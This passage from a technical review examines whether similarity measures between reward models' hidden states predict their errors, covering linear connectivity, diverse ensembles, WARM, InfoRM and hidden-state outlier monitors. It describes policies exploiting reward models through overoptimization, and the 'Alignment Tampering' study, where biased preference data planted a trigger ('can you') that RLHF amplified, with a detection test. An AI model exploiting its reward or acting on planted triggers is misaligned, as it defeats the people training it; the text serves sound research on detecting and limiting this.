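The antonym and number tests used 100 smaller BERT models, made by combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. None of the measures did well on either test. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied less here than on HANS, or that measures have more difficulty accounting for both kinds of seed at once. The measures did no better on image classifiers trained from scratch, where the correlations for Procrustes distance ranged from −0.23 to 0.17 across 19 kinds of corruption.

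Measures of internal similarity predict different behavior on new inputs moderately well for models that share their pretraining, but hardly at all for models that don't. A warning would be most valuable for reward models with different pretraining, because those disagreed most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, improved on these results by comparing whole networks instead of single layers. For each layer, they take the usual table of similarities between inputs and rescale each row into probabilities of jumping from one input to another. They then multiply all the layers' tables together and compute CKA between the two networks' products. A jump between two inputs is likely under the product only if a chain of inputs connects them, each similar to the next at the corresponding layer. Similarities that persist through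 the network therefore tend to count for more than those found in a single layer.

The Spearman correlation rose to 0.41 on the antonym test and 0.20 on the number test, from previous bests of 0.24 and 0.12. The corresponding values of Kendall's tau are 0.29 and 0.14. (The paper's table has the two column labels the wrong way round, as its figures for the older measures show when one compares them with the originals.)

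These are improvements, but the correlations are still weak. Squared, they account for 17% and 4% of the variation in ranks. The older figures are also averages over eight layers, some of which did much better than others. On the number test, ordinary CKA reached 0.26 at layer 6, higher than the new measure's score with all eight layers, although nobody would have known beforehand to choose layer 6. The 100 models also come from only ten pretraining runs, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent models would.

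### Blending two models' weights

Hidden states are not the only internals that one can compare. Two models fine-tuned from the same network have weights that correspond one to one, so it is possible to average them and see whether the result still works. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did this with the same 100 BERT classifiers that Ding and colleagues tested on HANS. For models A and B with weights θ_A and θ_B, the method is as follows:

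1. Compute the blend αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B for α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. Run the network with each set of blended weights on 512 ordinary examples and record the loss.
3. Compare each blend's loss with the same blend of the two original losses. The largest excess is the height of the barrier:

barrier = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

If A and B each have a loss of 0.5 and the half-and-half blend has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is at least 0.3. Two models without a barrier are linearly connected. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights, linearly connected models lie in the same valley, or basin, and a barrier is a ridge between two basins.

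Juneja and colleagues mostly used a stricter version, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between A and B. For example, if the losses along the line are 0.5, 0.4, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.5, there is no barrier between the two ends, but there is a barrier of 0.05 between the second and fourth points.

When they grouped the 100 models by convexity gap, two clusters appeared. Connections were good within a cluster and poor between the two.

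| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS pairs with the same words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The models in the smaller cluster behave as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster are more responsive to grammar, which leads them to accept any complete clause of the first sentence as true more often, as if "If the dog barked, the cat ran" implied that the dog barked. The smaller cluster tends to do better on such pairs.

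The clusters' ordinary accuracies differ by half a point, which is 2.5 standard deviations within the larger cluster, so the smaller cluster may simply contain worse models. Juneja and colleagues reply that a general difference in quality wouldn't make the smaller cluster better at one kind of trick pair. That is a good answer for MNLI, but it is less convincing for their second task, recognizing when two questions have the same meaning. The clusters' average scores on that task differed by 0.7 points on ordinary questions and 1.2 points on questions with rearranged words, but relative to the spread among models, the difference on ordinary questions was larger. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models stood apart from the rest, and it generalized best.

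The clusters also tended to persist during training. On the question task, models near the middle of a cluster moved further in as training continued, while some near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted toward the larger one. On MNLI, training loss alone could predict how models would do on HANS. So it might be possible to detect a bad strategy early, without a special test set. The straight-line distance between two models' weights, a much simpler measure, also separated the clusters well, so it's unclear whether the barriers themselves matter.

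This method would take little compute to try on two reward models with a common origin, using the loss on held-out preference pairs. But it may work less well on them than it did on BERT. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, generalized better on HANS and showed no clear clusters. Training the output layer before the rest of the network also removed most of the clustering. Current reward models start from networks with far more pretraining than BERT or RoBERTa.

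Blending also can't detect every difference. In the earlier toy case where only the heads differ, every blend of the heads gives the same test scores, so the loss is constant even though the optimized policies differ. In general, no barrier can arise between two linear heads on the same frozen network, because the preference loss is convex in the head's weights.

### The best measure depends on the task

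Ding and colleagues concluded that Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, but a larger benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), found no single best measure. *ReSi* compared 24 measures on six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs, while Procrustes distance was consistently in the upper half. Preprocessing also affected the scores. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first remove overall scale scored 0.49 and 0.86 at separating BERT models trained on true labels from models trained on partly or wholly random labels.

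One of the six tests resembles the problem of a reward model that relies on length. The researchers added an artificial feature to the training data that always matched the correct label for some groups of models and matched it less often for others. A measure scores well if it shows hidden states to be more similar within groups than between them, and a perfect score is 1. For one image classifier, CKA and Procrustes distance both scored 1.00. For BERT on movie reviews, they scored 0.38 and 0.43, and the best of the 24 measures, those that compare nearest neighbors, scored 0.64. These measures may therefore be poor at detecting which language models depend on a shortcut.

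Khandaita and Gerken report scores of at least 0.96 for all their variants on this BERT test. I would treat these scores with caution, because some of the variants are weighted averages that give an ordinary measure two thirds of the weight, and on most other tests they score much like that measure. The figures for the older measures match those in *ReSi*, so a difference in setup between the two papers could explain the variants' higher scores.

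Two other tests in the benchmark use models that differ only in their seeds. One compares internal similarity with accuracy gaps, and the other with differences between the models' individual outputs. For BERT on movie reviews, CKA correlated at −0.06 with accuracy gaps and 0.48 with output differences. (A positive value means that less similar models behave less alike.) Output differences are the better analogy for reward models, but researchers can measure them directly, without hidden states.

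Results on these tests don't reliably carry over from one dataset to another. The table compares ordinary CKA at the last layer with the multi-layer version from Khandaita and Gerken. SmolLM2 is a small language model from Hugging Face.

| Model and behavior | Dataset | CKA | Multi-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy gaps | Movie reviews | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| BERT, accuracy gaps | MNLI | 0.18 | −0.09 |
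| SmolLM2, output differences | Movie reviews | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| SmolLM2, output differences | MNLI | 0.08 | −0.31 |

The new measure was clearly better on movie reviews and worse on MNLI, where its predictions for SmolLM2 even went in the wrong direction. Khandaita and Gerken also used different layers for different tests. For BERT, they combined five layers spread through the network to predict accuracy gaps, but only the last two to predict output differences. A developer with two new reward models would have no results to guide the choice of layers.

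Results for the standard measures were more encouraging in a study of vision models. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 networks on 20 image datasets, most of them unlike the training data. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance tracked the networks' behavior best. Linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear map from one network's hidden states predicts the other's, did only moderately well.

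Part of that success probably comes from easy comparisons. The 19 networks included untrained ones with random weights, which behave very differently from trained ones, and Procrustes distance clearly separated the two groups. Two reward models with the same accuracy would be much harder to tell apart. Bo and colleagues also trained a new linear readout on each network for each dataset, so their results describe what a linear readout can extract from the hidden states. A reward model's existing head may use only a small part of that information.

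### Language models that play games together

A stronger reason to look inside a model would be evidence that internal similarity predicts something even after accounting for behavior. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) report such evidence in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, though not about reward models. They paired 23 language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, with each other and with themselves, for a total of 276 pairs. They first measured each pair's internal similarity as the average CKA over all combinations of layers. The pairs then played four games that reward cooperation and worked on four creative writing tasks.

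Pairs of more similar models cooperated better. In one game, a model chooses a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and its partner guesses the word. The predicted number of correct guesses was 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. In the writing tasks, similar pairs produced less varied responses, but the quality was about the same.

Similar models may do better together only because they make similar choices. To check, Potter and colleagues added the gap between the two models' choices to their regression for three of the games. In the first, players decide how much money to put into a shared pot. In the second, they each demand a share of a dollar and get nothing if the demands add up to more than a dollar. CKA still predicted earnings in both games, while the gap in choices did not. In the third game, where players guess two thirds of the average guess, the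 gap predicted the score and CKA did not.

So in two of the three games, internal similarity contained information that this measure of behavior missed. But the measure compared only one number per player and round, and a fuller record of the models' behavior might have explained the effect. Similarity remained a significant predictor when the regression included model family, tokenizer and size, but the 23 models also differ in many uncontrolled ways, and Potter and colleagues suggest that similarity may be a proxy for hidden factors such as shared training data.

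The first third of the layers gave the strongest predictions, which the researchers attribute to a shared understanding of words. In BERT, the middle layers were the most informative about HANS. Neither result supports looking only at the last layer of a reward model.

### Fixed tests and a policy that searches

Most of the generalization tests above use a fixed set of inputs, often written to expose a weakness that somebody already suspected. During optimization, however, a learned reward determines the policy, which produces the responses people later use to judge that reward, as Higuchi and colleagues point out. A difference between reward models that is too rare to affect a fixed test can dominate those responses.

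Suppose reward models A and B agree about everything except a phrase that appears in 1% of the initial policy's responses. B overrates the phrase so much that any response containing it wins. In a test set of 1,000 ordinary responses, about ten would contain the phrase. In best-of-64 sampling, 47% of the responses that B selects would contain it (1 − 0.99⁶⁴), and in best-of-256, 92% would. A similarity measure computed on ordinary responses would have to detect a difference that affects only 1% of them, and CKA is poorly suited to this because such a rare difference contributes little variance.

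The size of an error matters too. Slight and severe errors on an example lower a classifier's accuracy by the same amount. For a policy optimized against a reward model, one badly overrated kind of response can matter more than many small errors. A measure that predicts accuracy on HANS might therefore fail to predict how an optimized policy behaves.

The HANS result is still a reason to run the experiment on reward models, because it shows that models with nearly the same test accuracy can differ internally in ways that are visible on ordinary inputs and related to how they generalize. The closest match to the HANS setup would be reward models fine-tuned from one base model with different seeds. Even there, a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6 would leave about two thirds of the variation in ranks unexplained, and a reward model's behavior on inputs found by a policy searching for high reward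 is likely to be harder to predict than its behavior on a fixed test.

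## Do varied ensembles and hidden-state monitors limit overoptimization?

Varied ensembles and hidden-state monitors have reduced overoptimization in several experiments, but they do little about errors that all the reward models share. These experiments test the value of internal difference only indirectly, because none of the studies below appears to have computed CKA or a similar measure between reward models. If internal difference carries information about errors, an ensemble's average should be more reliable when its members differ, and unusual hidden states should be a sign that a policy has begun to exploit a reward model.

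### Shared errors and individual errors

As the fourth section showed, averaging reward models reduces only the errors that they don't share. The score that member i gives a response can be split accordingly:

rᵢ = r\* + b + eᵢ

where r\* is the gold reward, b the error that all members share and eᵢ the member's own error. The spread of the members' scores, a common measure of uncertainty, also reflects only the eᵢ, because b moves all the scores together. If five reward models all overrate lists by one point, their spread gives no sign of it.

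Ensemble members can have very different hidden states and still make the same errors, or have the same hidden states and make different errors, as the two toy cases in the third section illustrate. To measure how much their errors differ, researchers need a gold reward to subtract from each member's score.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves a theorem about ensembles of n reward models drawn independently from the same distribution of training runs, where r̄ is the average reward over that distribution. As n grows, the gold reward of the best policy for the ensemble's mean score approaches that of the best policy for r̄, and the expected gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. In the favorable case mentioned in the fourth section, r̄ equals the gold reward r\*. Otherwise r̄ is r\* + b, where b is the error the models share, and the ensemble converges to a policy that exploits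 this error.

For example, suppose that length doesn't affect the gold reward, but every member of the ensemble overrates long responses by 0.5. With λ = 0.25, the best policy multiplies the initial odds of a long response by e², or about 7.4. If half of the initial responses were long, 88% will be long after optimization, regardless of the ensemble's size.

The proof limits the difference in gold reward between two policies to a multiple of the typical difference between their reward functions, measured on the initial policy's responses. In the worst case, this multiple grows exponentially as λ falls, from about 7 at λ = 1 to about 12,000 at λ = 0.25 for scores between −1 and 1. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a small ensemble under a weak KL penalty.

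It does fit the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. Errors specific to a pretrained network are part of b if all members share that network, and part of eᵢ if each member has its own.

### Pushing LoRA members apart

Pretraining a network for each member is expensive. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, looked for a cheaper source of variety. Their ensemble consists of LoRA corrections to one frozen language model. In a layer with weights W, member n uses

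W + BₙAₙ

Here Aₙ has k rows, far fewer than the layer's width, and these rows determine which input directions the correction responds to. Bₙ turns the resulting k numbers into a change in the layer's output. The members start with different random Aₙ, but the spread of their scores indicated uncertainty poorly. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the members were too alike because each learned only a small change to the same network.

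To push them apart, they stack the matrices A₁ to A_N into one matrix A. If all members respond to the same directions, A has rank k, and if all the directions are independent, it has rank Nk. Rank is hard to optimize, so they use the nuclear norm ‖A‖\*, the sum of A's singular values, in its place. Training maximizes

log σ(mean score of the preferred response − mean score of the other) + γ ‖A‖\* / ‖A‖

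where γ sets the weight of the diversity term. Dividing by the Frobenius norm ‖A‖ prevents the network from increasing this term simply by enlarging its weights. For five members, the ratio is at most √5, or 2.2, times as large as the highest value that identical members can reach. However, random matrices are already close to the maximum. With k = 8 and a width of 4,096, they reach more than 99% of it, so the term may mainly keep the members from growing alike during training.

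The term hardly affected accuracy. On preferences for helpful replies, a five-member ensemble built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 72.0% with the term and 71.0% without it. On summaries, both versions scored 69.7% with a much smaller model.

The term had a clearer effect on the spread of scores during optimization. Without it, the spread rose quickly until the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50, after which the spread no longer distinguished good responses from overoptimized ones. With the term, the spread kept rising gradually. But variety alone didn't prevent overoptimization. When a policy maximized the varied ensemble's mean score on the summary task, the gold reward still fell substantially. The decline stopped only when Zhai and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to the spread.

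The main comparison was with a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so it doesn't show how much the diversity term added beyond the benefit of having five members and a penalty. The training loss applies to the average score, so some of the spread may arise because members can disagree as long as their average is right. Zhai and colleagues measured variety in weights and scores, but not in hidden states, and they didn't measure how strongly the members' errors correlated.

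### Averaging weights instead of scores

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaged reward models (WARM), a method that combines an ensemble's members into a single reward model by averaging their weights. Running this model takes no more compute than running one member. If the members' weights are close together, its score is nearly the average of their scores. Each member's weights equal the average θ̄ plus a deviation δᵢ, and to first order, member i's score is the score at θ̄ plus a term linear in δᵢ. The deviations sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel when the scores are averaged. The average score therefore differs from the score at θ̄ only by terms of second order and higher, which are small when the deviations are small.

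Averaging the weights of ensemble members can go badly wrong when those weights are far apart. Suppose model A has the hidden state (q, l), for quality and length, and its head uses only the first entry. Model B has the same two neurons in reverse order, (l, q), and its head uses only the second. Both models score a response by its quality alone. Averaging their weights makes both neurons (q + l)/2 and gives each a head weight of ½, so the averaged model's score is (q + l)/2, which depends on length as much as on quality.

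WARM therefore needs members that start from the same network and are close enough in weight space to be averaged, like the linearly connected classifiers in the previous section. This rules out the separately pretrained members used in Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create variety within one network by copying an MLP into eight "experts" and training them on preferences. One expert processes every token, and a router chooses among the other seven. After training, they merge the experts into a single MLP by weighted average. In PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, the merged models with four or six active experts generally kept a higher gold reward than WARM and three kinds of four-member ensemble, although their gold reward still declined after its peak.

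Giving the varied experts more weight helped only up to a point. Fu and Xue got the best final result when the shared expert had 50% of the weight, instead of its usual 75%. When they lowered its share to 10%, the policy overoptimized, and when they raised it to 90%, the final gold reward was the lowest of the four settings. These reward models were weak, as even the best configuration ordered only 58% to 61% of test pairs correctly. The comparisons vary the number and weight of the experts, so they give little evidence about how different the experts' hidden states or errors were.

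### Passing the hidden state through a bottleneck

Another approach is to restrict what a single reward model can represent. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, insert an information bottleneck between the last hidden state and the score. An encoder turns the hidden state into a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of a short vector, with 128 entries in the best configuration. The model draws the vector at random from these distributions, and a small network computes the score from it. Training maximizes

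log-probability of the human choice − β · (KL₁ + KL₂)

where KL₁ and KL₂ measure how far the vector's distribution for each response is from a standard normal distribution. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response costs nothing and carries no information. If its mean is instead 2 or −2, depending on some feature of the response, its KL divergence is 2. With β = 0.1, that costs 0.4 per pair, whereas guessing every preference at random would cost only 0.69. The model should therefore keep a feature only if it is useful enough for predicting preferences.

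Unlike the edits to bias directions in the sixth section, the bottleneck doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular bias, but it can keep a bias that predicts the labels well.

In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, optimizing against a standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model eventually lowered the gold reward. With InfoRM, the gold reward kept rising, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

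*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to four language models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the standard reward model and InfoRM had almost the same held-out accuracy, at 74.7% and 74.4% on helpfulness and 73.6% and 73.2% on harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses, and the table shows how often the InfoRM policy won and lost (the rest were ties).

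| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness prompts, won / lost | Harmlessness prompts, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.1% / 13.4% | 69.7% / 5.9% |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 34.8% / 22.0% | 49.6% / 19.9% |
| WARM | 58.2% / 15.1% | 57.8% / 14.3% |

The first row comes close to the experiment that nobody has published. It compares a standard reward model with InfoRM, which adds an internal bottleneck. The two models had the same pretrained network, the same preference data and nearly the same accuracy, but produced policies of very different quality. However, given their accuracies, they could agree on anywhere from 49% to 99.7% of the helpfulness pairs, and Miao and colleagues report neither the actual agreement nor the similarity of the models' hidden states. The bottleneck may also have changed the size of the score differences,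 which affects reinforcement learning. On harmlessness prompts, the standard reward model overtook InfoRM when an ordinary KL penalty was added.

### A bias that three robust designs amplified

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested what happens when preference data contains a bias. They trained a Qwen model so that, for prompts containing the phrase "can you", its better responses tended to include the word "AI" and its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

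PPO against an ordinary reward model trained on these pairs raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues repeated the test with WARM, InfoRM and RRM. RRM augments the training data to help a reward model separate relevant signals from artifacts.

| Reward model | Highest share of responses with "AI" | Highest win rate against the initial policy |
|---|---|---|
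| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |

InfoRM and RRM slowed the spread of the word "AI", but the responses also improved less. In best-of-n sampling, the word became more common at nearly the same rate with all three designs, as would be expected if they shared an error. Every WARM member learned from labels in which "AI" predicted quality, so averaging preserved the bias, and InfoRM's bottleneck would tend to keep a feature that helped predict those labels.

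The reward models were only part of the cause. Four strong public reward models preferred responses without the word when the content was similar, yet best-of-n sampling with them also selected more responses containing it, because this policy's responses with the word were better. To isolate the reward models' effect, Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary policies against reward models that had learned from the biased pairs. By the time the win rate peaked, the share of responses containing the word had risen from 10% to 21% for a Qwen model and from 11% to 15% for a Llama model. The shared error therefore had an effect by itself, but a much smaller one than in the main experiment. These tests built in the shared error by design and measured the policies' behavior, not variety in the reward models' hidden states.

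### Outliers as a warning sign

Researchers can also use InfoRM's short vectors to monitor a policy for overoptimization. In 2024, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label responses as overoptimized if they were excessively cautious, off-topic or repetitive. Most of these responses lay far from the initial policy's responses in the bottleneck space. To track this during training, the researchers grouped the optimized policy's responses into clusters and measured each cluster's distance from the nearest initial response. For a policy trained against a standard reward model, this measure jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

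The 2025 version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where s is a response's vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the initial policy's vectors. This distance measures deviations relative to the usual variation in each direction. A deviation of 0.5 counts as 5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only as 0.5 in one with a standard deviation of 1. CKA has the opposite tendency. Ordinary Euclidean distance separated the overoptimized responses poorly.

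Subtracting a multiple of D from the reward discourages the policy from producing outliers. On the harmlessness prompts in the table above, InfoRM had lost to the standard reward model with a KL penalty, but with this change it won narrowly, 33.9% to 27.1%.

Both InfoRM papers report that the signal did not carry over to ordinary reward models. Outliers in those models' hidden states didn't reliably mark overoptimized responses, and some were normal responses. The papers attribute this to the more scattered hidden states of a network without a bottleneck. Another likely reason is that a response can be unusual in directions that the reward head ignores.

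The evidence for this negative result comes from t-SNE plots, which compress the vectors to two dimensions and can distort long distances. A Mahalanobis test on the full hidden states might do better, though estimating a covariance matrix for vectors with 4,096 entries takes far more responses than for vectors with 128. For now, it would be unwise to monitor a standard reward model this way.

Even a good outlier detector would probably miss some shared biases. In the alignment-tampering experiments, the initial policy already wrote many responses containing "AI", so more of them wouldn't look unusual. Hahm and colleagues therefore sampled 512 responses per prompt and tested whether the high-scoring and low-scoring ones formed distinct clusters in the language model's hidden states. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased policy and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word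 phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the trigger. The test was much weaker at detecting individual triggered prompts, with a false positive rate of 56%.

Each of these monitors compares responses within one model. They provide evidence that hidden states can contain information about errors, but they don't test whether a difference between two reward models' hidden states predicts a difference in their errors.

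### Giving the reward model access to the policy

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe that responses with the same preference label have more similar hidden states in the policy than responses with different labels, especially in later layers. R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model) therefore adds an attention module that lets the reward model use the policy's last-layer hidden states when it computes a score. The weight on this input increases as training proceeds.

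After each policy update, R2M adjusts the attention module and the reward head and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen. It needs no new human labels because it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preference pair. An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores.

Huang and colleagues tested variants of the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares responses with those of a reference model.

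| Reward model during reinforcement learning | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Only the reward head updated | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M, added parts not trained | 24.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The result with noise is good evidence that the hidden states themselves contributed. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 78.6%.

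It is less clear that R2M limits overoptimization. The main evidence is benchmark performance after training, and a policy can improve on a benchmark while still exploiting its reward model. R2M also moved the policy further from its starting point than the frozen reward model did. Because R2M learns from its own rankings, it could reinforce an error it already makes consistently, such as overrating lists. Huang and colleagues did not measure how reward models differ in their errors or hidden states. They showed that a policy's hidden states can help a reward model judge that policy's responses.
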